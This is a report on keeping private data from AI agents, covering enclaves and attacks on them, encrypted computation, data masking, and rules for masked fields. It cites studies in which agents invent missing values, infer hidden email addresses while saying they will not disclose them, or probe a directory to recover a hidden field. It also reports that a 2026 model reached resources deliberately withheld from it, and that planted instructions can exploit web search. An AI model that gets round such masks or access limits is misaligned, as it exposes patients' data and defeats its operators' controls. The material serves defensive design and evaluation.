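An agent has to interact with systems outside the enclave, where the enclave no longer protects the data. When the clinic's agent looks up an appointment, it can send an encrypted request from the enclave to the clinic's own database, and the provider learns only that a message was sent. But the insurer must receive the birth date in readable form, and the email provider may receive the whole email.

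In WhatsApp, if a question needs current information, the model in the enclave writes a web search query, which goes out as plain text to Meta's ordinary computers and then to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query. It also limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, shows users what the model searched for, and lets them turn web search off.

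These limits reduce the damage, but a 41-character query like "Maria Lopez 14 March 1961 type 2 diabetes" still reveals whom it is about, whether or not Meta knows who sent it. In its list of threats, Meta states that features on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so planted instructions can't expose anything to outsiders. This can't be right while web search is on, and elsewhere in the same white paper Meta cites planted instructions as a reason for the five-query limit.

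Even encrypted messages reveal their size and timing. Meta's design hides the size of the traffic between some of its models because it could reveal how a model had classified a request. Similarly, someone who sees an enclave contact a kidney clinic every Tuesday could guess that its user is a patient there, without reading any of the messages.

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, an enclave system designed for agents and prototyped on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. Starting a separate confidential machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents in one machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to keep them apart. A program with higher privileges than the agents checks each tool call against written rules and records it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Omega does not protect the outside services themselves.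 In their survey *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) conclude that some of the parts are mature but that no broadly established framework yet protects a working agent from end to end.

Suppose someone did build a perfect enclave, with flawless chips and software. The clinic's agent reads Maria Lopez's record inside it and has to email her about her eye screening. Her file lists two addresses, and the agent picks the one at her employer. It writes that she should come in because of her diabetes, and the email tool delivers the message. Her employer now knows her diagnosis, even though the provider has learned nothing, the attestation is genuine and every byte of memory stayed encrypted.

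The enclave worked as designed, but the clinic still has to check recipients with information-flow control to stop the email. An enclave can make this check more trustworthy, because attestation can prove to the clinic that the provider's machine is running the check.

### Attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the third, which works on DDR4's successor, DDR5. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and equipment that costs less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this type of equipment was about $170,000.

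With this access, Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys that sign attestations from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for an unprotected computer, and the clinic's checks in step 5 would accept the report. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs outside any enclave, and extracted signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave.

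Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD took the same view of a related attack and planned no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change how its current chips encrypt memory. In his blog post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address. Meta quotes an industry group's definition of an enclave that supports him, since it lists people with physical access among those who must not be able to read the data.

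This dispute matters to the clinic because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has physical access to the servers. The clinic hoped it wouldn't have to trust either company, but it still has to trust their physical security and their staff. How much this weakens an enclave depends on who owns the data centre. An employee of a large cloud company would have to tamper with a server without a colleague noticing, whereas the owner of a small hosting firm could do it alone. Some operators now check that a chip is in a known data centre, or accept only chips on a list. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its service for a similar purpose.

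Other attacks need no physical access:

- Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, uses only software. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host can use it to read and change the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations, and it works every time.
- *TDXRay* shows how the host of an Intel enclave can infer what users ask a language model without reading the enclave's memory. A model looks up each piece of a prompt in a table, and the host can observe which parts of the table the model uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that programmers can prevent this in the software inside the enclave.
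- StackWarp lets an attacker steal keys and passwords from AMD enclaves. AMD rated the flaw as low in severity and issued patches, according to SecurityWeek.

Fabricked is the most worrying of these for a clinic, because it lets a dishonest provider get everything the enclave was meant to withhold. When a chipmaker issues a patch, the clinic should refuse servers that lack it, as WhatsApp does by requiring a minimum version of AMD's built-in software. An enclave still stops an honest but curious provider from reading or keeping the record during normal operations, but it gives less assurance against a provider willing to attack its own machines.

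### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Cryptographers have two ways to avoid trusting the machine at all. One is homomorphic encryption, in which a server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the owner of the secret key can read.

A toy cipher shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. A server that has only the 8 and the 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 after dividing by 33. To decrypt, the owner raises 17 to the secret power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 8, which is 2 × 4. The server has multiplied two numbers without seeing either of them or the answer.

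This cipher is far too weak for real use, and it doesn't support addition. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted data, which is enough to approximate every computation in a language model. The clinic would encrypt Maria Lopez's record, the provider would run the model on it, and only the clinic could decrypt the resulting tool call. A thief who copied the server's memory would get nothing readable.

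Secure multi-party computation instead divides the data among several servers. Say two servers are to add the ages 65 and 48, keeping only the last three digits of every number:

1. The clinic splits 65 into 812 and 253, which add up to 1065, and 48 into 377 and 671, which add up to 1048. It picks the first number of each pair at random.
2. Server A receives 812 and 377 and adds them to get 189.
3. Server B receives 253 and 671 and adds them to get 924.
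4. The clinic adds the two results, 1113, and keeps the last three digits, 113, which is 65 + 48.

Each of the two servers sees only numbers that look random. The data stays secret only if the servers don't combine their numbers, so different organisations should run them. Multiplication is harder than addition because the servers have to exchange messages to do it, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word.

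Neither technique would have stopped the email to the employer. The model's output still depends on the whole record, and the clinic's software would decrypt the mistaken tool call and carry it out.

Both are also much too slow for agents. Forough and colleagues say that calculations take 100 to 10,000 times as long, which they call impractical for interactive work with models of a billion parameters or more. In the ToolFence tests, an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds per task. If almost all of that was the model's computing time, the same task on encrypted data would take between ten minutes and seventeen hours.

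## What an agent can no longer do when values are hidden

When a clinic hides a value from its agent, the agent has to treat records that differ only in that value the same way. This makes no difference for many tasks and helps with a few. For the rest, the hidden value determines the right answer, so the agent has to guess.

### What each step needs from a value

For some tasks, the agent only has to know that a value exists. It can offer a confirmation by email if it knows that the record contains an address. Other tasks need a property that some replacement methods preserve: whether two mentions have the same value, the value's format, its order or size, or its link to the outside world. Still others depend on what the value means, as when somebody reads "sudden loss of vision" and knows that the patient can't wait until next week.

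Most of the rebooking needs little from the hidden values:

| Step | What it needs | With the values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Find Tuesday's 10:00 patient | Nothing, since the agent searches by time | Works |
| Match the referral letter to her | That two names match | Works with consistent stand-ins, fails with a bare [NAME] |
| Check her insurance | The real number and birth date, but only at the insurer | Works with references |
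| See whether she will be 65 by the visit | The order of two dates | Works if a program at the clinic compares them |
| Book the slot | Which record to change | Works with references |
| Email her | That an address exists, and the real one at delivery | Works with references |
| Choose between her two addresses | Whose address each one is | Works only if the record labels them |
| Decide whether the visit can wait | The meaning of the diagnosis and notes | Fails |

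The last step fails however good the method is. Suppose that two of the 22 patients affected by the doctor's absence need to be seen at once, that the clinic has two early slots, and that the agent sees the same [DIAGNOSIS] and [NOTE] in all 22 records. There are 231 ways to pick two patients out of 22, so an agent that guesses has a 1 in 231 chance of choosing the right pair.

Labeling the urgent visits would solve the problem, but that requires reading the diagnoses. A nurse could do it, or a small model on the clinic's own computers. The agent would then see only "urgent" or "can wait", so it would no longer be judging which visits are urgent, and the provider would still learn one rough fact about each patient's health.

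### SlotGuard and the value of format

Losses of format are easier to repair. Software agents constantly handle file paths such as /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf, which reveals a user, a company and an employee who is about to lose his job. If the software replaces the whole path with PATH, the model can't tell that it leads to a PDF in the legal folder. Xia and Park presented SlotGuard, which keeps these clues, at a workshop in July 2026. It works like this:

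1. Rules on the local machine search everything the agent is about to send for known folders, email addresses, access keys and similar values. A small local model can suggest others, such as a sensitive file name, and the software accepts a suggestion only if the exact text appears in the input.
2. The software replaces the private parts of a path and leaves the rest. The example becomes [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf.
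3. It replaces each access key with a false key of the same format. With a label like API_KEY, the model may conclude that the key is missing, or write a command that no longer runs.
4. It keeps a record of how each value reappears later, for example in pieces or inside a longer string, so that it can hide those too.
5. When the model calls a tool, the software checks that each stand-in for a path exists, has the right type and leads to a permitted folder. It then puts the real value in, on the local machine.

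Xia and Park tested four models on 200 invented software tasks. They compared SlotGuard with generic redaction and with typed placeholders, which are reversible tokens much like NAME_7Q2X. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Model | Raw text | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
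| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Restoring the real values was therefore not enough. Li and colleagues found something similar in hospital queries, where the agent did much better when references replaced only the sensitive characters. In a smaller trial, SlotGuard completed ten of twelve tasks. It completed six when Xia and Park removed either the path endings or the false keys.

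In these tests, preserving the format of hidden values didn't require giving up privacy. Xia and Park planted 852 access keys in 200 agent sessions. With typed placeholders, or with false keys but no record of reappearances, 23.5% of the planted keys leaked, because anyone could reassemble a key that the session showed in pieces. The full system leaked none. But the folder name "legal" stays visible unless the detector recognises it as sensitive, and so could a name like "oncology" in a clinic.

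The tasks were also easy, since three of the models completed all of them on raw text. With generic redaction, every model completed exactly five of the 200 tasks, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the format of the stand-ins and little on the models' ability. A second test used 160 items, made from four variants each of 40 file names in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work. SlotGuard scored 87.5–95%, compared with 90–95% on raw text, but the model only had to select the right file.

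Tasks like these can't show what happens when an agent needs to know what a document says. An agent deciding whether layoff_bob.pdf may go to the whole staff learns little if it sees only the name [SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf. Xia and Park also didn't use records from real companies or include an attacker who tried to reconstruct the hidden values.

### Why Salesforce stopped masking data for its agents

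Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, hides personal data from the models behind many of its AI features. The company calls this masking, but it is a kind of tokenization, because the software puts the real values back into the answer. In 2024 Salesforce switched masking off for Agentforce, its platform for agents, and kept it for simpler features such as suggested replies. According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, masking slowed the agents down and hindered their planning and actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers. The article gives no figures. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (June 2025) confirms that masking was off to improve performance and accuracy.

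Salesforce gives the example of a user who asks an agent for accounts similar to a given one. The agent needs some details of that account, but not all of them. A contact's name and phone number are almost irrelevant to whether two companies are alike, and a program inside Salesforce could compare sales figures without showing them to the model. Deciding which similarities matter is harder. If the model can read that one customer is a chain of dentists, it may suggest a chain of opticians, but it can't make that connection if it sees only the placeholder [COMPANY_1].

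Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a training page, describes two other failures. In the first, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app, but the software hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model can't identify the app. In the second, the software hides a ten-digit sales order number because it mistakes it for a phone number. Hiding these values doesn't protect anyone's privacy. The clinic would have the same trouble if its software hid the names of medicines that look like surnames.

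Salesforce instead relied on contracts that bar providers from keeping customer data, and then moved one provider's models inside its own trust boundary. Salesforce (2025) announced on 14 October that customers in regulated industries could use Claude in Agentforce this way. The models run on Amazon's cloud service, and Anthropic says all of Claude's traffic stays within Salesforce's private network. By August 2026, Salesforce had made Claude the default model in some Agentforce products.

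Atlan's *Agentforce Data Governance* reports that masking remains off for agents as of December 2026, though Atlan sells a complementary product. Customers can still withhold particular fields, in which case an agent loses access only to what they have chosen to hide. Salesforce's *How Data 360 Works > Governance* describes rules that hide values in the database depending on who is asking, and these rules also cover Agentforce.

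Hosting the model inside the boundary, like using an enclave, addresses only the worry about an outside provider, but it leaves the agent with everything it needs for planning. ServiceNow, a Salesforce competitor that sells software for running company services, has made a different choice. It applies its customers' masking rules before data leave their systems, including for AI agents.

### Evidence from finance, medicine and law

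Finance researchers have measured the loss of meaning most carefully. They often hide company names from a model because its training data may include what happened to the company later, which would make its predictions worthless. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested what other information this removes. They gave GPT-4o-mini about 2,500 transcripts of companies' calls with investors about their results, and asked how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade each company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the outcomes.

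When the model's score on the raw transcript was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely. The difference was 4.7 points when a detector had replaced names and numbers with labels, and 4.9 points when a language model had hidden the details and rephrased the text where necessary. Hiding the details thus made the scores 20–23% less informative. The models are old now, but the pattern also held for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, and for predictions of share prices.

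Wu and colleagues explain the loss with the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. The announcement is a bad sign if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but at a very profitable technology company it may show that managers are controlling costs. With the names and numbers hidden, the two sentences are identical. To see how often this happened, the researchers had the model rate ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage in support of each rating. About 41% of the loss arose because the model no longer gave a reason or relied on a different passage, and the other 59% because it quoted the same passage but judged it differently.

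The researchers also propose a way to find the documents that suffer most. Let *R* be the model's score on the raw text and *A* its score on the version with hidden values, both standardised, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them across all documents. Then:

gap = |*A*/*ρ* − *R*|

The correlation in the data was about 0.9. A document with *R* = 1.5 and *A* = 0.9 therefore has a gap of |1.0 − 1.5|, or 0.5. The score on the hidden version predicted downgrades less well when the gap was larger. Computing the gap doesn't require knowing what happened afterwards, so a clinic could have a model on its own computers rate the urgency of both versions of a few hundred letters, then look at the letters with the largest gaps.

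In medicine, the losses depend heavily on the task. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) reports that the score for extracting medications from medical texts fell only from an already poor 0.371 to 0.346 after de-identification. The score for classifying sections of a record started at 0.749 and fell by 0.072 when realistic surrogates replaced the hidden values, but by only 0.038 when plain labels did, even though surrogates make the text look more natural.

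The same work measured the effect of hiding too much by comparing the names a program found in European court judgments before and after de-identification. Agreement was 0.898 when the software hid only what it was fairly sure about, but 0.478 when it hid everything doubtful. The cautious setting protects more people, so an organisation that handles legal documents has to choose between exposing some personal details and hiding too much, unless it gets a better detector.

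Some de-identification errors reverse the meaning of a text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), which examines language models that de-identify medical records, lists errors that include deleting doses and removing "stop" from "stop smoking". An agent that reads the result has no sign that a word is missing.

Leaving out medical facts has a different effect from leaving out names. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of patients with back pain, the models leaned towards common diseases when they had only the patient's main complaint. Their diagnoses improved markedly when they also had answers from a structured questionnaire, but one measure of triage accuracy got worse.

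*LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared a small model's answers to raw and redacted versions of general requests, and judge models preferred the answers to the raw prompts 75–80% of the time. *Redakto* (2026) also tested general requests and found no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases. Both can be right, because a judge may prefer a slightly more specific answer even if the other would also be good enough. Neither result is strong evidence about whether an agent can finish a task.

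### When hiding a value helps

Hiding a value can improve a decision that shouldn't depend on it. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more calls than similar ones with names common among Black Americans. An agent that screens applications may have learned the same preference from human writing. If it sees [NAME] on every application, it can't favour one of two otherwise identical candidates because of the name. An address or a student society may still reveal the applicant's race.

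As in the layoffs example, hiding the name makes two texts identical. Here that helps the applicants because they didn't differ in any relevant way, whereas the analyst lost information about a real difference between the two companies' positions.

An organisation can test which kind of detail it is dealing with. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses pairs of case descriptions that differ in only one demographic detail. If a model gives the two patients different diagnoses, the detail caused the difference, although the test can't show why. This is a concern partly because doctors have historically underdiagnosed anorexia in men. A clinic whose agent fails this test could hide patients' sex from it when it sorts referrals.

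But the same detail may be medical evidence in another case. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test with 330 published cases, each in eight versions that vary the patient's race and sex. The researchers left out breast diseases and others that are much more common in one sex. A model would probably diagnose those less accurately without knowing the patient's sex.

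### Which losses engineering can remove

Restrictions hamper an agent even when they hide no data. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve coding agents in August 2026 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Under the strictest rules, agents could reach only approved websites, change files only in a few folders and do nothing that needed administrator rights, but they could still read every file. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop, but it spent 167% more per task.

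Davidovich and colleagues then separated the tasks that the rules made impossible from those they only made harder. Seven tasks had no permitted solution, and without them the losses fell to between 2.4 and 13.5 points. For 50 of the other tasks, the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strict rules, and average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. The remaining 32 needed a different solution, and success on them fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The researchers could therefore predict where the agents would struggle before running them.

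Part of the apparent loss came from the scoring. On one task, every run failed because the original check looked for a tool in a forbidden folder. Once the check accepted the tool in a permitted folder, 80.6% of the runs passed.

Better engineering can remove many of the losses from hidden data, most clearly delay. The fastest accurate detector that Yashwant and colleagues tested added 0.15% to a model call that took about nine seconds, and SlotGuard's rules usually take less than a thousandth of a second per turn. The delay Salesforce complains about therefore probably comes from its own detectors or the number of calls its agents make. According to Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, turning masking on also limits a model to 65,536 word pieces at once, roughly 50,000 English words, even if it could otherwise handle more. Hiding names doesn't require such a limit. Engineers can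 also fix broken formats, stand-ins that tools can't use and order numbers mistaken for phone numbers.

When a task depends on what a value means, hiding the value from the agent unavoidably limits what the agent can do. An engineer can hide less, or give the judgment to a person or model allowed to read the value, but can't design a stand-in that keeps a diagnosis secret and also lets the agent work out everything the diagnosis implies. CaMeL's drop in completed tasks falls between these unavoidable losses and those that better engineering can fix, since stronger models have narrowed the drop but not removed it.

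Before it buys anything, a clinic can test which jobs an agent could do without seeing the hidden values. It could take a hundred past bookings and ask an experienced receptionist to handle each one using only the tools and text the agent would get. If she can work as usual, the agent should lose little from not seeing the values. If she needs a workaround, such as ringing the insurer because she can't compare two dates, the clinic should expect slower work and more mistakes until somebody builds a tool for that step. If she can't tell which of two patients should be seen first, the clinic has to show the agent more or leave that choice to a nurse.

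## How an agent should treat a masked field

Suppose the clinic's agent reaches a step that needs Maria Lopez's birth date and finds only [DATE_1]. It could make up a plausible date, hunt for the real one in an old letter, or pass [DATE_1] to the insurer's tool. It could also skip the step and tell the receptionist, or ask her whether the patient is over 65. The clinic will want some of these and not others, so it needs rules. Five cover most cases:

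- Do not invent the value.
- Do not look for it by another route.
- Pass its reference on unchanged.
- Report any step left undone.
- Ask for the least disclosure that would be enough.

### The rules in practice

An invented birth date does more harm than a blank, because the insurer's form accepts it and the mistake may only surface when a claim fails. But the clinic has to let its agent fill in some values. If the lookup tool requires a number of free slots to list and the receptionist didn't give one, the agent can reasonably use ten. The clinic should forbid the agent to invent facts about people or any value that determines where data or money goes.

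Whether an agent may look elsewhere for a missing value depends on why it is missing. If a clinic never recorded a patient's phone number, finding it in the referral letter is helpful, but if the clinic withheld the number, the same search defeats the mask. The agent can only tell these cases apart if the software marks them differently, for example as "none recorded", "withheld" and "lookup failed". *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) describes a system that can instead remove a hidden field from both the tool's description and its results. An agent that doesn't know the field exists won't look for it, but may tell the receptionist that the clinic has no phone number for the patient.

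The agent may also see a withheld date by accident, because the detector missed it in an email from the patient's daughter. It should then keep using the placeholder [DATE_1] and tell the clinic about the detector's error without repeating the date.

Models already pass on references fairly reliably. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small open models write summaries and reply letters from invented documents that contained placeholders such as [PERSON_1]. In 760 English answers, the models altered 65 placeholders, but the software recognised the altered forms and restored all but one placeholder. In Russian, it restored about 95% of the name placeholders, and most of the failures occurred because the software, not the models, gave surnames the wrong endings. One of the two models also invented 106 placeholders, some for organisations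 that the document didn't name.

Software that accepts slightly altered placeholders is convenient when a person will read the result but risky for tool calls, because [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_11] differ by one character and refer to different patients. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter design that restores a placeholder only if it matches an issued one and passes further checks, and leaves all others unresolved.

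A useful report on a skipped step names the step and the field: "I booked the visit but could not check whether she will be 65, because her birth date is withheld." *From Explicit Elements to Implicit Intent* (2026), which describes a method for inferring people's intentions from records of their behaviour, has the model report such gaps in a fixed form, marking an input "skipped" if a hidden field makes it impossible to calculate and "degraded" if the remaining fields allow an estimate. A skipped input adds nothing to the final score. A clinic shouldn't copy that scoring rule, because an agent that scored urgency this way would move patients down the list because their test results were hidden.

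Reporting that a field is masked can itself disclose information. "I could not open the HIV result" reveals that there is one, so the agent should send such messages to the receptionist and keep them out of emails to the insurer or the family.

When the agent needs information from a masked field, it should ask for the smallest fact that lets it continue. The answer to "Will the patient be 65 on the day of the visit?" is enough to choose the right insurance form, and a program at the clinic can provide it. If the receptionist does the step herself, the agent learns nothing, but she loses time. Small answers can together reveal the masked data, so the software has to count them.

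### Reasoning about a hidden value

An agent handling a pension claim with a masked birth date should recognize that the claimant is probably an older person and take that into account, for example when choosing which leaflets to enclose. But it shouldn't enter a guessed birth year, such as "1958", on the form.

An agent should draw a conclusion about a masked field only if the task needs it and the person who masked the field would have let the agent read that conclusion in plain words. This is a better test than how certain the conclusion is. Sixteen yes-or-no answers prove a birth date, and the clinic would object to them far more than to a rough guess. The agent should also keep the conclusion as vague as the task allows and never write it where readers expect a recorded value.

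For the pension claim, "probably retired" passes this test, but "born in 1958" fails. At the clinic, the agent may use the appointment type "diabetic eye screening" to warn Maria Lopez that the eye drops will blur her sight and that she shouldn't drive home. It must not add "diabetic" to a message for the scheduling add-on. If the clinic has hidden a colleague's email address, the agent must not guess it from her name and the pattern of the other addresses, even if the guess would be right. A wrong guess might send the letter to a stranger.

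The test gives a bad answer when the agent sees signs of danger that its task doesn't require it to interpret. Say the clinic hides allergies from its booking agent, but the agent may read a letter that mentions a rash after penicillin, and another letter prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Booking a visit doesn't require any conclusion about allergies, so the agent would say nothing. The clinic should therefore add an exception that tells an agent that sees signs of danger to ask someone who is allowed to read the field to check it.

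### What agents do when information is missing

Most of the available evidence concerns information that is missing rather than withheld for privacy, but it still shows whether agents notice a gap and what they do about it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether models would act without knowing their task. They took moments from the middle of runs in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history and current situation unchanged. The models could either act or ask what the task was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. Two of the four other models, both small, acted in more than 90% of responses in all three environments.

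The models acted more often when the next step looked obvious. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a particular step, such as after it had just picked something up, and in 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. Across the models, some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway. Many of these actions, such as opening a cupboard, would do no harm, but in the shop the obvious next step could be a purchase. If clinic agents behave the same way, they are most likely to act despite a masked field when they are in the middle of a routine.

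Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine open models 174 requests for biomedical software tools, each of which left out a value that the tool required. The agents invented the missing value in up to 62.1% of requests, depending on the model and its settings. The most accurate set-up still did so in 27.6%. No set-up handled the gap correctly in more than 5.7% of cases, although many of the other answers contained no tool call and so did no damage.

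Across the study, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the agents' tool calls contained an invented value. If the clinic's agent invented values at the same rates, independently in each of its five calls, between 25% and 67% of rebookings would contain at least one. The real risk to patients should be lower, because most of the inventions were software settings, options and file paths that the user hadn't stated.

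Tzanis and Klontzas also built agents that can't invent anything, because they write no text. A model picks each value from a list that ordinary software compiles from the request and the tool's description, and the agent asks the user for any required value that isn't on the list. These agents handled 86–94% of the incomplete requests correctly. In a few cases, they replaced the missing value with a different one from the same request. A clinic could build its agent this way and put [DATE_1] on the list, so that the agent could choose it but couldn't write a date of its own.

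Training might also teach agents to ask. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small models serving simulated customers. In some conversations, they randomly replaced about 40% of the customers' sentences with "[inaudible]". After training on full conversations, the larger model completed 53.9% of shopping tasks when tested on full conversations, but only 41.2% when the test conversations had gaps. A version trained on conversations with gaps did no better, at 39.2%.

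Bao and colleagues then told the agents in their instructions that replies might be incomplete. On booking tasks, the agents asked for more information five times as often after an incomplete reply, but their success rate changed by less than two points. They didn't know what to ask for. They listed as missing about half of the details they had already received, and even when told which details were missing, they didn't act on it.

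A different kind of training did help. Before each step, the agent had to write down what the task required, what information was still missing and how it was trying to get that information. During training, the software used these notes to compare runs that had reached the same situation. The smaller model then completed 76.8% of the booking tasks with gaps, against 72.0% after ordinary training. That gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of a single set-up, but the method also scored best or tied for best in ten of twelve comparisons. Agents can probably learn to ask for the right thing, but not just by practising on incomplete conversations.

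Training an agent to try to recover every missing detail could make it worse at leaving masked fields alone. A customer whose sentence got lost wants the agent to recover it, but a clinic that has withheld a birth date doesn't want the agent to work it out.

Millstone and colleagues come closest to testing masked fields directly. They work at Redpanda Data, a software company that has built a control system of this kind, and they put a simplified version of it between agents and two simulated business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In 1,065 trials with all the controls on, four answers contained an exact email address that the agent had never received. The agents had worked out the address from a visible name and the usual form of the organisation's addresses, sometimes while explaining why they would not disclose it. In another trial, the agent searched the directory by the hidden address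 field and reported how many entries matched each fragment it tried.

Four in 1,065 is about 0.4%. Some of the 71 tasks involved no hidden address, so the rate must have been higher on those that did. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and newer ones may be better both at guessing and at refraining from it.

### False values that look real

All five rules assume that the agent can see that something is hidden, but it can't when realistic surrogates replace the real values. Maria Lopez's record now gives her name as Ruth Keller, her date of birth as 2 November 1958 and her postcode as 73114, and nothing about it looks odd. That postcode is in Oklahoma City, hundreds of miles from a clinic in Chicago, so an agent trying to spare her the trip may offer her a phone call instead of the eye screening she needs. The agent has invented nothing and has no skipped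 step to report. The software then restores Maria's real name, and she receives a message offering the call.

*CIPHER* (2026) uses a comparison that could measure this problem. Models answer the same questions twice, once with redacted records and once with plausible false values in some of the gaps. The correct answer may differ between the two versions, so the test measures how the visible details affect a model's answers and doesn't penalise a model for treating a false value as true.

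The clinic could tell the agent that the names, birth dates and postcodes in its records are substitutes, and that it must use a tool to find out ages and distances. The provider would also see this notice. Surrogates give some protection to names that the detector missed, because a real "Maria Lopez" among invented names looks invented too. A notice that listed each replaced value would remove that protection, because any name not on the list would have to be real. A notice that mentions only the kinds of data avoids this problem, and a similar notice didn't help the model in Jathanna's test recover any values behind surrogates.

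The agent might also overreact to the notice by doubting the dose or the appointment time, or by writing in a letter that the patient's name isn't real. The notice should therefore list which fields are true. No one seems to have published measurements of how agents respond to such a notice, but a clinic could run the same fifty bookings with and without it and count the decisions based on a false detail.

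The agent doesn't need the notice to translate or polish a letter. When it has to make decisions from the record, the risk of acting on a false fact seems worse than the little that the notice reveals. The clinic can also avoid most of the problem by using surrogates only for names (an agent shouldn't infer anything from a name anyway) and visible references such as [DATE_1] for everything else.

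### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. A masked field will often be one of those. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models should not get round restrictions by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and should seek clarification as needed. The rule against getting round restrictions would rule out asking a second agent for a masked birth date, or finding a hidden address by counting search results. The Spec also supports reporting what was left out, because its section on honesty says models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about (Newsroom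 America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

Obviously false surrogates, such as addresses at example.com, can make a real record look like a test, and an agent may take less care if it thinks it is in a test. The Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation.

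Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a description of the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, which it also uses in training. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. It also disclosed in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, that early versions of a 2026 model had several times gained access to resources the company had deliberately withheld from them.

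### Instructions and enforcement

The clinic can write its rules into the agent's instructions, or have software enforce them. Millstone and colleagues compared the two. Some agents had no rules about data, some had six rules in their instructions, and some had the six rules plus the control software:

| Outcome | No rules | Rules only | Rules and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
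| Answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Answer revealed a protected fact in any form | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested job | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The figures in the first row are uneven by design, because instructions can't stop a tool from returning a field once the agent has called it. The rows on answers are a fairer test of how the agent behaves. The written rules prevented many disclosures in those answers, but about one in eleven still revealed something protected. The rules did much less to prevent forbidden changes.

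The drop in completed jobs looks worse than it is, because the scoring counted as failures the ten of 71 tasks that the software was supposed to refuse and the two it was supposed to hold for approval. Agents succeeded 71.7% of the time on the 54 tasks where the software only hid or changed something, and 90.0% of the time on the five it left alone. The researchers chose most tasks because a rule applied to them, so agents should complete a larger share of jobs on an ordinary day at a clinic.

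Millstone and colleagues also tried adding a reviewer, a second model that read each message from the agent and could replace it. In most trials of this setup, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6, protected data still reached the agent or a forbidden action went through, because the reviewer only read the text afterwards. The reviewer also sometimes replaced useful answers.

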